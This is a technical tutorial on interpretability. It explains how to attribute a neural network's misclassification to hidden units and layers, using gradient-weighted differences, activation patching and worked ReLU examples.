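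To compute gradient-weighted differences, we need numbers instead of on/off states. We could average each unit's activation over many correctly classified inputs, but the network may not be able to reach the resulting state. If a unit outputs 2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid this problem in DeepLIFT, a related method that measures changes from a reference. They choose a reference input and run it through the network, so the hidden activations are consistent with one another.

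Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and say it depends on domain knowledge. They guide the choice by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use an all-black image because the background is black. For DNA, they use either the expected frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results. They leave open how to compute a good reference from data.

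A neutral reference, such as the all-black image mentioned earlier, keeps almost nothing of x, so for a photograph the change is usually large. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also points out that black is ambiguous, because it can mean that information is missing but is also a valid pixel value. Other neutral references have problems too. For slides of human tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found that an average reference tended to favour the more common class, and used samples from the opposite class instead. A blank image also has no true label, so it cannot show what the network does when it classifies correctly.

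### Misaligned positions

Subtracting activations assumes that each unit receives comparable content in both runs. In a convolutional layer, each unit corresponds to a position in the image, and two different photographs rarely have the same thing in the same place. Suppose a filter responds to wheels, and its activation is 1 on the left in x and 1 on the right in x′. The activation differences are 1 and −1, although both pictures contain one wheel. If the gradient is 2 at both positions, the scores are 2 and −2, which sum to 0. If the gradient is 2 on the left and 0 on the right, the filter's total score is 2, and the shift in position looks like a cause of the error.

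One remedy is to pool each channel by averaging its feature map over all positions before subtracting. The wheel filter then has a difference of 0. But pooling requires a single gradient per channel, with the loss of accuracy described earlier for Grad-CAM, and it hides errors that depend on position. Fully connected layers, like those NNrepair examines, have no positions to align.

The alternative is to align the images. Cropping may be enough for similar pictures. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, match positions within the feature maps. They try copying each cell of one map into every cell of the other and keep the swap that most raises the desired class's score. On a 16 × 16 grid, finding a single swap takes 65,536 trials. The swap with the highest score may still be meaningless. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) gives the example of a bird's wing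 replaced by another bird's head, and therefore favours swaps between regions that show the same kind of thing.

Prompts have the same problem when they differ in length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes such pairs from its patching experiments. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead matches stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one sentence can correspond to "Black Plague" in another.

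### The two directions of patching

After choosing x′, we can patch from the right run into the wrong one (denoising, as language-model researchers call it) or from the wrong run into the right one (noising). With the contrast input (0.6, 0.6), the two can disagree. The right-class score stays at 0.5 throughout, so the network misclassifies the input whenever the wrong-class score is above 0.5.

| Units copied | Wrong-class score, right run into wrong | Wrong-class score, wrong run into right |
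|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 (error) | 0.2 (correct) |
| u1 | 1.0 (error) | 1.4 (error) |
| u2 | 1.4 (error) | 1.0 (error) |
| u1 and u2 | 0.2 (correct) | 2.2 (error) |

As in the earlier logic-gate case where the right answer requires both units, correcting either unit alone does not repair the error, because both must have their correct values. The score moves by the same amount in both directions, 1.2 for u1 and 0.8 for u2, which are also their gradient-weighted differences. The effects on the label differ between directions only because the label changes at a threshold. In networks where later units switch on or off, the effects on the score can differ too.

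A successful repair does not show where the error began. Copying v1's value from the contrast run corrects the label, but v1 only passes on the changes in u1 and u2. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a value copied from the correct run already reflects the correct values of everything before it. Patching in the other direction, from the misclassified run into the contrast run, can miss units whose effect other units can replace. They cite a study of language models in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one.

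Narrow contrasts, which change one property at a time, are recommended for finding candidate units. To test whether a set of units is complete, researchers can corrupt everything outside the set on a wide range of prompts and check whether the behaviour survives.

### Repeating with several contrast inputs

Any single x′ differs from x in accidental ways, so a practical check is to repeat the calculation with several contrast inputs and report which units keep their rank. In the first table, u2 scores 0.8 every time and ranks first or second in its layer, while u1 ranges from first to a tie for last. The check can miss units like u3, whose gradient at x is zero, because they score zero whatever the contrast. With the gradient at x′, u3 scores 2.0, 0 and 3.0, so repeating the check with that gradient is also worthwhile.

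The contrast inputs should vary in their accidental features but share the format of x. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for the connections behind a behaviour in the language model Gemma-2-2B, keeping the target prompts fixed while changing the contrast prompts. On one task, using unrelated web text as the contrast reduced the overlap with the original set of connections to 0.07, where 1 means identical. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the search failed completely when the contrasts lacked the multiple-choice format.

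Some instability may be harmless. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that different contrasts in protein language models recovered a shared core of components, though some added many extra components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied how common the words in a copying task were and found different connections each time. In the four largest of their five models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance. They suggest keeping the connections that most repeated runs select. A full ranking is more informative than a top-ten list because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues, a cut-off turns small fluctuations in scores into different sets of components.

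The other settings should stay fixed while the contrast varies. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran thousands of combinations of settings on one task in GPT-2 small, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements about how the model worked. Fixing the type of contrast prompt lowered this share only to 70.9%, while fixing the evaluation measure lowered it to 59.4%.

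## How inactive ReLU units remove contributions

In the worked network, u3 scores zero when the gradient is taken at the failing input, even though v2 became inactive because u3 fell from 0.2 to 0. This is because backpropagation multiplies by the slope of every later unit on the path, and an inactive ReLU such as v2 has a slope of zero.

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the effect of inactive units in terms of paths. They write ReLU as the pre-activation times a gate, which is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is then a sum of terms, one for each path through the layers, plus terms for the biases. Each term contains the product of the gates on its path, so one inactive unit removes the whole term. The gradient with respect to a hidden unit likewise includes only the paths whose later units are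 all active.

The only path from u3 runs through v2, which is inactive on x, so u3 scores zero however much its activation changed. Even if u3 were itself active on the failing input, with a value of 0.05, v2 would still be inactive and u3 would still score zero. Explaining the difference between the wrong-class and right-class scores doesn't help either, because u3 also reaches the right-class score only through v2.

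*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT work, points out that a ReLU has a gradient of zero when it is inactive, even though its inactivity can carry information. Its small example has a ReLU that is active on the reference and inactive on the input, like v2. The researchers also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns, while DeepLIFT found both. This result is weaker evidence about ReLU than it may seem, because the hidden layers used PReLU, a variant with a learned slope for negative inputs.

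### Four cases for one ReLU

Let z be a unit's pre-activation on x and z′ its pre-activation on x′. The actual change in its output is max(z, 0) − max(z′, 0). The first-order approximation at x replaces this with the ReLU's slope at z times (z − z′). The unit can be active or inactive on each input, which gives four cases, and the worked network has an example of each. The contrast input is (1, 1), except in the row for a unit that is inactive on both inputs, where it is (0.6, 0.6).

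| Unit is active on | Actual change | Linearised change | Actual minus linearised | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs | z − z′ | z − z′ | 0 | v1: 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| neither input | 0 | 0 | 0 | v2: 0 − 0 = 0 |
| x only | z | z − z′ | z′ (zero or negative) | u2: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| x′ only | −z′ | 0 | −z′ (negative) | v2: −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |

The approximation is exact if the gate is the same on both inputs. If the gate opens or closes, the actual change minus the linearised change is −|z′|. This difference is never positive because the graph of ReLU bends upwards and so never falls below its tangent line.

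The effect of a unit's error on the wrong-class score depends on the sign of the weights that follow. Unit v2 has an output weight of −2, so its error of −0.5 becomes +1.0 in the score. The true rise is 1.0 larger than the first-order estimate, which accounts for the entire shortfall in the first-layer total. With an output weight of +2, the estimate would have been 1.0 too high. Errors from different units can therefore cancel or accumulate when a layer's scores are summed.

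Taking the gradient at x′ reverses the sign of the error. If the gate changes, the actual change minus the linearised change is then +|z|, the unit's distance from its threshold on the failing input. Suppose a unit's pre-activation falls from 0.5 on x′ to −5 on x, so its output falls by 0.5. The gradient at x gives a change of 0, an error of 0.5, while the gradient at x′ gives a fall of 5.5, an error of 5. For a fall like this, the error from using the gradient at x is never larger than the unit's activation on the contrast input, whereas the gradient at x′ can overestimate the fall by any amount.

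### Restoring u3 in the failing run

Activation patching shows that u3 can change the prediction despite its zero score. If we overwrite u3 in the failing run with its contrast value of 0.2, v2 has a pre-activation of 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5 and becomes active. The wrong-class score drops to 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 and the right-class score rises to 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the network now gives the correct label.

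| Units restored | Sum of their scores | Wrong-class score | Right-class score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | wrong |
| u1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | wrong |
| u2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | wrong |
| u1 and u2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | wrong |
| u3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | correct |

Units u1 and u2 make up the entire first-layer total, but restoring both does not correct the misclassification. u3 is the only unit in this layer that corrects the label when restored alone, and patching only the top-scoring units would miss it. A zero gradient combined with a large activation difference is a good reason to patch a unit directly.

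As u3 rises from 0 to 0.1, v2 stays off and the wrong-class score does not change. From 0.1 to 0.2, the score falls at a rate of 10, for a total drop of 1.0. Using the gradient at x treats the whole interval as flat and gives an effect of 0. Using the gradient at x′ treats the whole interval as steep and gives 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, twice the true effect. Copying the failing value of u3 into the contrast run also changes the score by 1.0, so neither gradient gives the true effect in either direction.

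A restoration also needs caution because it can create a combination of activations that no input produces. In the worked network, u1 = 1.2 and u2 = 0.4 require x2 = 0.6, while u3 = 0.2 requires x2 = 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a case where such a combination is misleading. Adding the average difference between two classes to the activations for an input of one class flips the predicted class, but the flip depends on a ReLU unit that is inactive on every natural input in the example. When the altered activations are moved back into the range of natural ones, that unit switches off and the flip disappears.

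Unit v2 is a milder case because it is also active on the real contrast input, with the same activation of 0.5. Restoring u3 therefore turns on a part of the network that operates on correctly classified inputs. In a larger network, one can distinguish the two cases by listing the units that the patch switches on and checking which are ever active on ordinary inputs.

### Scores that lose only part of a contribution

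In a wide network, most units have many paths to the output, and usually some of those paths contain no inactive ReLUs. A unit's score is therefore more likely to leave out part of its effect than to be exactly zero. A partial score is harder to notice than a zero, and it can even have the wrong sign.

Suppose u3 also fed v1, with a small weight of 0.1. Unit v1 is active on x, so u3 would have a gradient of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and a score of −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. This negative score suggests that the change in u3 slightly lowered the wrong-class score. But restoring u3 would reduce the wrong-class score by 0.96, because it would add 0.04 through v1 and remove 1.0 through v2.

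These losses become more likely as more hidden layers follow a unit, because a path is open only if every later hidden unit on it is active. If half the units in each layer were active, independently of one another, a unit with one hidden layer after it would have half its paths open on average. With five hidden layers after it, only 1 in 32 would be open. Real gates are not independent, but the comparison explains why a small score in an early layer is weaker evidence of a small effect than the same score near the output. In the last hidden layer of a standard classifier, the activations feed the logits directly, so no later gate can block their contributions.

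Max-pooling can also remove contributions. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several activations, and only that activation receives the gradient. Suppose a unit takes the maximum of a and b, where a is 3 on both x and x′, and b is 0 on x and 5 on x′. The output rises from 3 on x to 5 on x′ entirely because of b. But with the gradient taken at x, b scores zero because it receives no gradient, and a scores zero because its activation does not change.

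### Scoring after the nonlinearity

The four cases also explain why activations give better scores than pre-activations. An activation difference already includes the effect of the unit's own ReLU gate, whereas a score based on the pre-activation difference only approximates that effect linearly.

The table compares each version of the score with the true effect, which is the drop in the wrong-class score when we replace the unit's value in the failing run with its contrast value. The drop is the same whether we replace the activation or the pre-activation.

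| Unit | True effect | Activation, gradient at x | Pre-activation, gradient at x | Activation, gradient at x′ | Pre-activation, gradient at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| u2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| u3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| v1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| v2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When computed from activations before the ReLU, the scores for u2 and v2 are wrong with either gradient. When computed from activations after the ReLU, they are exact with both gradients, even though v2 is inactive on x.

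Using activation differences does not correct the score for u3, because the inactive ReLU belongs to a later unit, but it gives a smaller error than using pre-activation differences. With the gradient at x′, the pre-activation of u3 falls by 0.4 while its output falls by only 0.2, so the pre-activation score is four times the true effect and the activation score is twice the true effect.

### Units that cancel each other out

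If a unit is inactive on both inputs, the four-case table gives no error, but this holds only for the combined change in everything that feeds the unit. The individual contributions may still be large and cancel out. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, call this a conflict. Their example is a unit that helps to estimate the risk of a heart attack:

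output = ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2)

Here x1 stands for chest pain, which raises the risk, and x2 for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are 1, the pre-activation is −0.1, so the output is 0, the same as on the reference, where both inputs are 0. Gradient-based methods therefore give both inputs a score of zero. However, setting x2 alone to 0 would raise the output to 0.9, so x2 was suppressing a substantial response to x1.

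The same arithmetic applies if x1 and x2 are hidden activations instead of symptoms. Comparing the unit's state on the failing and contrast inputs would then reveal nothing, because the gate doesn't change between them. Only changing one activation at a time would reveal the conflict.

The gradient estimate can also be wrong when a later unit is active on both inputs. For the unit ReLU(a − b), suppose a = 3 and b = 1 on x, and a = 0.5 and b = 0 on x′. Restoring a alone to 0.5 takes the pre-activation from 2 to −0.5, so the output drops from 2 to 0. The gradient estimate is a drop of 2.5, because it doesn't account for the ReLU outputting 0 when the pre-activation is negative.

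Dejl and colleagues report that, on average, 49% of the neurons in the simple layered networks they analysed took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglected. This suggests that conflicts are common in trained networks, but the figure may not apply to pairs of similar inputs. Dejl and colleagues typically compare an input with a neutral reference, such as all zeros, whereas a similar input would differ from it in fewer ways.

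In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested scoring methods on networks whose behaviour they knew in advance. They built one network by hand with ten ordinary features and ten cancellation features, each of which can negate the effect of an ordinary feature. When this happens, the gradients in the hidden layers go to zero. They defined the correct scores by setting features to zero and recording the change in output. They compared several methods on 1,000 test points, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it again on ReLU networks trained on data for the same task.

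| Method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

The errors are average squared distances from the correct scores, so lower is better. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference to the input, and Shapley value sampling measures what each feature adds when features are introduced in random orders. On the hand-built network, all three methods that rely on backpropagation had the same error, about three times that of Shapley sampling. The tie makes sense if the conflicted units stay inactive along the whole path from the reference to the input. Their output then doesn't change, so DeepLIFT has no difference to attribute through them, and the gradients through them that integrated gradients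 averages are all zero.

Changing features separately was not enough. KernelSHAP, which also tests combinations of features but fits a linear model to the results, had the highest error of all, 0.470.

The gradient methods did better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads a conflict over several neurons, so fewer gradient signals disappear completely. The hand-built network is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The trained networks also learned the task imperfectly, so some of the scoring error on them may come from the networks rather than the scoring methods. The benchmark scores input features, so it shows how inactive ReLUs affect backpropagation in general but does not measure how often hidden units receive the wrong score.

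### Zero gradients and erratic gradients

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call zero or near-zero gradients saturation. Saturation is easy to confuse with shattering, their term for another weakness of deep ReLU networks, in which gradients vary wildly between nearly identical inputs. Saturation can also occur without a ReLU. Their example is the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but is almost flat at x = 1, so multiplying the gradient there by the change in x gives only 0.034.

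A zero gradient can be stable under small changes to the input. In the worked network, v2 stays off until x2 exceeds 0.9, and the failing input has x2 = 0.6, so we could move that input by up to 0.3 in any direction and u3's score would still be zero. Averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input, a common remedy for erratic gradients, would also give zero unless the noise was large enough to switch v2 on.

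Gradients can be erratic when an input lies close to many thresholds. If the failing input had x2 = 0.89, the gradient for u3 would be 0, but at 0.91 it would be −10, even though the output would barely change. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that the number of such jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) analyzed networks before training and found that the gradients of standard networks look more like white noise as depth increases. Residual networks, whose skip connections carry information around blocks of layers, greatly reduced this effect.

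Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained image classifiers that differed only in how much they smoothed the ReLU's corner at zero. They repeated the experiment with ten random starting points on each dataset. The closer the function was to a true ReLU, the grainier the gradients with respect to the pixels became.

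Lee and colleagues tested this problem separately by measuring how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. For gradient times input, the measure was 1.9 on the hand-built network and 96.6 on trained ones, with a large spread between trials. For Shapley sampling, it was 0.8 and 1.0, respectively. Training therefore made gradient times input much more erratic, although it made the conflict test easier.

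We can detect erratic gradients by repeating the calculation on slightly altered failing inputs. To detect a misleading zero, we need to change the unit enough to activate the later ReLU, either by patching the unit or by taking the gradient at x′.

### GELU and SiLU

Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU or SiLU, which have no sharp corner. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both multipliers change smoothly between 0 and 1, while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GELU and SiLU also have a positive slope just below zero.

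We can show the difference by replacing only v2's nonlinearity in the worked network. In each version, the pre-activation of v2 is −0.5 on x and 0.5 on x′, and restoring u3 lowers the wrong-class score by exactly 1.0.

| Nonlinearity of v2 | Slope at −0.5 | Score of u3, gradient at x | Score of u3, gradient at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| GELU | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| SiLU | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.48 |

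Both smooth functions bring the estimates closer to 1.0, but neither makes them accurate. The improvement also depends on v2 being close to its threshold. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains that SiLU is negative for every pre-activation below zero and returns towards zero for very negative ones. It therefore has a minimum, at a pre-activation of about −1.28, where its slope is zero. Below that point, the slope is negative.

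A negative slope can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose that restoring an earlier unit would raise a SiLU unit's pre-activation from −5 to 1. The output would rise by 0.76, but the slope at −5 is about −0.027, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.16. With a ReLU, the estimate would be zero, which misses the rise but does not reverse its sign. Dejl and colleagues also find that gradient-based methods can miss conflicts in networks with either ReLU or GELU.

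One can also soften the gates only in the backward pass, leaving the network itself unchanged. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) does this for ReLU, so that inactive units near their threshold still pass some of the gradient. With its softening parameter set to 1, v2 would have a backward gate of 0.31 and u3 would score 0.62. But the gate of v1, which was correctly 1, would drop to 0.86, making the previously exact scores of u1 and u2 too small. The scores also depend on the softening parameter, so 0.62 does not measure how much u3 contributed.

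### Where ReLU is still in use

Exact zeros remain a concern mainly in image classifiers. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe ReLU networks as the most common kind for visual data. The older networks in much of the literature on explanations, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all use ReLU.

Language models have largely moved to smooth activation functions. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) notes that many modern models with gated layers use SiLU instead of GELU. For each unit, a gated layer computes two numbers, passes one through the activation function to get the gate, and multiplies the gate by the other number. The slope with respect to either factor is proportional to the other, so if the gate is close to zero on the failing input, a change in the other factor gets almost no score. A gated layer can therefore hide a contribution much as an inactive ReLU does, although the score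 is rarely exactly zero.

Adding a sparse autoencoder to a language model also reintroduces hard gates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. Many use ReLU or a related threshold to produce those zeros. A feature's own activation difference is unaffected, because it is measured after the threshold. But a gradient that passes back through the autoencoder to an earlier unit flows only through the features that are active on the failing input. A feature that is active on the contrast input but inactive on the failing input therefore adds nothing to the earlier unit's score, even if its absence caused the error.

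## What a layer's total shows about where the error arose

In a plain chain of layers, the exact effect of replacing a whole layer is the same at every depth. The worked network's totals, 1.2 in the first hidden layer and 2.2 in the second, therefore don't show that the second layer caused more of the error. Some papers do assign errors to single layers. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), for example, lists the most common confusions of an image classifier and names one responsible layer for each, such as the first convolution for deer mistaken for dogs, but layer totals cannot support a list like that.

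### Why the exact effect is the same at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network as a composition of functions, one per layer, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. We can cut such a chain after any layer l. The part before the cut computes the activations h_l(x), and the part after it, R_l, turns them into the wrong-class score:

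f_c(x) = R_l(h_l(x))

If we patch the whole of layer l from the contrast run into the failing run, the later part of the network receives only h_l(x′) and outputs R_l(h_l(x′)), which is f_c(x′). The score therefore drops by f_c(x) − f_c(x′), whichever layer we patch.

In the worked network, with x = (1.2, 0.6) and x′ = (1, 1), the score falls from 2.2 to 0 whether both inputs, all three first-layer units or both second-layer units are replaced with their values at x′. If the gradient-weighted differences were exact, every layer total would therefore be 2.2. Differences between the layer totals come from linearisation error and don't show which layer caused the misclassification.

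The table also includes the input as a separate layer. At x, the score's gradient is 4 with respect to x1 and −2 with respect to x2, so the input total is 0.2 × 4 + (−0.4) × (−2) = 1.6.

| Layer | Exact effect | Total, gradient at x | Total, gradient at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| First hidden layer | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Second hidden layer | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The ranking of the layers depends on where the gradient is taken. The second hidden layer has the largest total with the gradient at x but the smallest with the gradient at x′.

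The argument requires replacing every unit in the layer, at every position if the layer is convolutional, and it fails if a connection bypasses the layer. It doesn't rule out comparing units within a layer, because replacing one unit can have a very different effect from replacing another.

### How the total changes from one layer to the next

The differences between totals follow an exact rule. Let unit i in layer l feed unit j in layer l + 1 with weight w_ji. Let z_j and z′_j be the pre-activations of unit j on x and x′, and let g_j be the gradient at x with respect to unit j's activation. Backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to unit i's activation as the sum of w_ji · g_j over the units j that are active on x.

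To get the total for layer l, we multiply each of these gradients by the activation difference of unit i and add up over i. The biases are the same on both inputs, so the weighted activation differences that arrive at unit j add up to z_j − z′_j. This gives

total(l) = Σ g_j · (z_j − z′_j), summed over the units j that are active on x

total(l + 1) = Σ g_j · (max(z_j, 0) − max(z′_j, 0)), summed over all units j

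For each unit, the second expression contains the actual change in a ReLU's output and the first contains the linearised change. As the four ReLU cases showed, the actual change minus the linearised change is −|z′_j| if the unit has a gate change and zero otherwise. Therefore

total(l + 1) − total(l) = −Σ g_j · |z′_j|, summed over the units of layer l + 1 with a gate change

Between the input and the first hidden layer, u2 and u3 change gates. u2 has a gradient of 2 and a pre-activation of −0.2 on x′, so it contributes −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. u3 has a gradient of 0 and contributes nothing, so the total falls from 1.6 to 1.2. In the second hidden layer, only v2 changes gates. Its gradient is −2 and its pre-activation on x′ is 0.5, so it contributes +1.0 and the total rises to 2.2.

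If g_j is instead the gradient at x′, the same derivation gives +Σ g_j · |z_j|. Units u2 and u3 contribute 0.8 and −2.0, which takes the total from 4.4 to 3.2. Then v2 contributes −1.0, which takes it to 2.2.

Under this rule, only the ReLU changes the total. Convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation with fixed statistics are linear apart from a constant, so they don't change it. This is why the pre-activation scores of v1 and v2, 1.2 and 0, add up to the first-layer total.

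No ReLU follows the last hidden layer, so its total is exact. The error in any earlier layer's total is the sum of g_j · |z′_j| over all later gate changes. This error is −1.0 for the first hidden layer and −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 for the input. The input total is therefore more accurate, although more gates lie between it and the output. A total may be accurate only because large errors cancelled, so its accuracy does not show that the scores of individual units are accurate.

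A jump between neighbouring totals is still a useful warning. Here, tracing the jump of 1.0 leads to v2 and then back to u3, which scored zero even though restoring it corrects the label. Some methods distribute the whole change instead of using one gradient, which makes all the totals equal and removes even this apparent difference between layers.

### What a residual block adds

Many current networks are residual networks rather than plain chains. Each block reads a running state, computes an output and adds it to the state. The incoming state also bypasses the block unchanged, so replacing the block's output leaves the rest of the failing run in place.

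The equal-effect argument still applies to the running state as a whole. After each addition, the state contains everything that later blocks receive, so replacing all of it with its value on x′ reproduces the output on x′. In a language model, this means replacing the state at every text position.

Replacing only what one block adds to the state gives effects that differ between blocks. If a linear layer computes the score from the final state, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the starting state and all the block outputs. The change in each block's output, multiplied by those weights, is the block's direct effect, and the direct effects add up to the full difference in score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this direct logit attribution and uses it to find which components add an answer to the state. A normalisation step usually precedes the final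 layer, which makes the sum approximate. The original ResNet design also applies a ReLU after each addition, so an early block's output passes through later ReLUs before it reaches the final layer.

A block can also change what later blocks compute, and the direct effect doesn't include this. Suppose the state is a single number and its final value is the wrong-class score. The first block adds ReLU(state), and the second adds −0.5 × ReLU(state). The state starts at 1 on the contrast input and 2 on the failing input.

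| Part | Adds on x′ | Adds on x | Direct effect | Effect including later blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Block 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The score rises from 1 to 2. Restoring block 1's output in the failing run removes 1 from the state, but block 2 then subtracts 0.5 less, so the score falls by only 0.5. The direct effects add up to the full rise of 1, while the effects that include changes in later blocks add up to 0.5. Replacing the whole state lowers the score by 1 at every depth.

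A block's gradient-weighted difference estimates its effect on the output score, including its effect through later blocks, because backpropagation follows every path to that score. For block 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the gradient-weighted difference is also 0.5. Replacing the gradient with the final layer's weight of 1 gives only the direct effect. A ranking that mixed the two would compare different quantities.

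In trained networks, a component's direct effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components make up about 0.3. Later components can also perform worse after a removal, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

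*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found a similar response between whole layers. Removing early layers had large total effects, although these layers had almost no direct effect. Compensation was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the change in later layers' direct effects. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore miss the early ones, and ranking them by removal would understate some later ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that how researchers remove a component changes where they locate a behaviour.

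A large direct effect may also be unrelated to the error. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) measured how much each feed-forward layer contributed to the plus or minus sign that language models wrote in mathematical answers. In five models, the contributions were concentrated in a few late layers and rose at the same layers whether the sign was right or wrong. These layers produce the sign in either case, so the mistake could have arisen earlier.

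### Where a readout turns from right to wrong

"The layer at fault" can also mean the depth at which the network's intermediate state stops indicating the correct class. Finding that depth requires a readout, a rule that turns one layer's activations into a label. The simplest readout, called the logit lens, applies the network's own final layer to each earlier state. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used it on an image classifier and recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest logit. After they fine-tuned the network on blurred images, the correct class reached the highest logit at an earlier layer on new blurred images. They suggest that the improvement may lie in the mid-to-late layers, but say that this needs further investigation.

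In the two-block example, suppose the right class has a fixed score of 1.5. On the failing input, the readout gives the wrong class a score of 2 before block 1, 4 after block 1 and 2 after block 2, so it is already wrong before either block runs. On the contrast input, the corresponding scores are 1, 2 and 1. The readout switches to the wrong class after block 1 and back to the right one after block 2, even though the network classifies this input correctly, so a switch in the readout is not by itself a fault.

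The final layer may also be unable to read an early state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens relies on a format that earlier layers need not use, and that its results are correlational. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the leading answer, and that the model may use information that never appears as the leading answer.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well a particle-physics classifier's final layer separates two classes when applied at each depth. AUC rose by 0.862 at one late block and by only 0.006 at the next. The researchers call it premature to conclude that the late block made the whole decision, because the final layer had learned to read only the output of the late blocks. The size of the jump supports this caution.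 AUC cannot exceed 1, so it was below 0.14 before the jump, which suggests that the earlier state already separated the classes but in reverse order.

Training a separate readout for each depth reduces the problem of layers representing information in different formats. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached small classifiers at six depths of existing image networks and trained only these classifiers. In up to about half of the networks' errors, at least one internal classifier gave the right label before the final layer gave the wrong one. This evidence, from older networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-56, shows that the information was available to a new classifier, but not that the later layers had been using it.

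At each layer, Papernot and McDaniel find the 75 training examples whose activations are closest to the input's and look at their labels. They argue that when a network errs, one of its layers must have moved the input's representation from the right class towards the wrong one, since the input belongs to the right class.

Their results fit a gradual drift better than a single faulty layer. On altered inputs, the neighbours in the first layers often still had the right label, and the wrong label emerged in later layers. Combining the neighbours from all layers raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 0.7% to 94.4% under one attack, but only from 0.7% to 16.8% under another, so the depth at which the wrong label emerges depends on the attack. *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) also describes such errors as small deviations that accumulate through the layers.

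The argument that one layer must be responsible also depends on the readout. If the label starts right and ends wrong, it must change somewhere, but it could change more than once, and a different distance measure or number of neighbours could shift where it changes.

Signs of a misclassification can appear in a hidden layer before the label changes. In *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) examine a handwritten 9 that a network classified as a 5. Its nearest training examples were all nines in the first of two hidden layers, but a mixture of nines and fives in the second. For a correctly classified 8, the nearest examples were eights in both layers.

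In the earlier layer, the 9 was already about twice as far from its neighbours as the 8 was, and in the later layer it was five times as far. The network had represented the 9 as an unusual nine before any fives appeared among its neighbours, whereas a readout based on labels would place the error between the two layers. This single image illustrates the method but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

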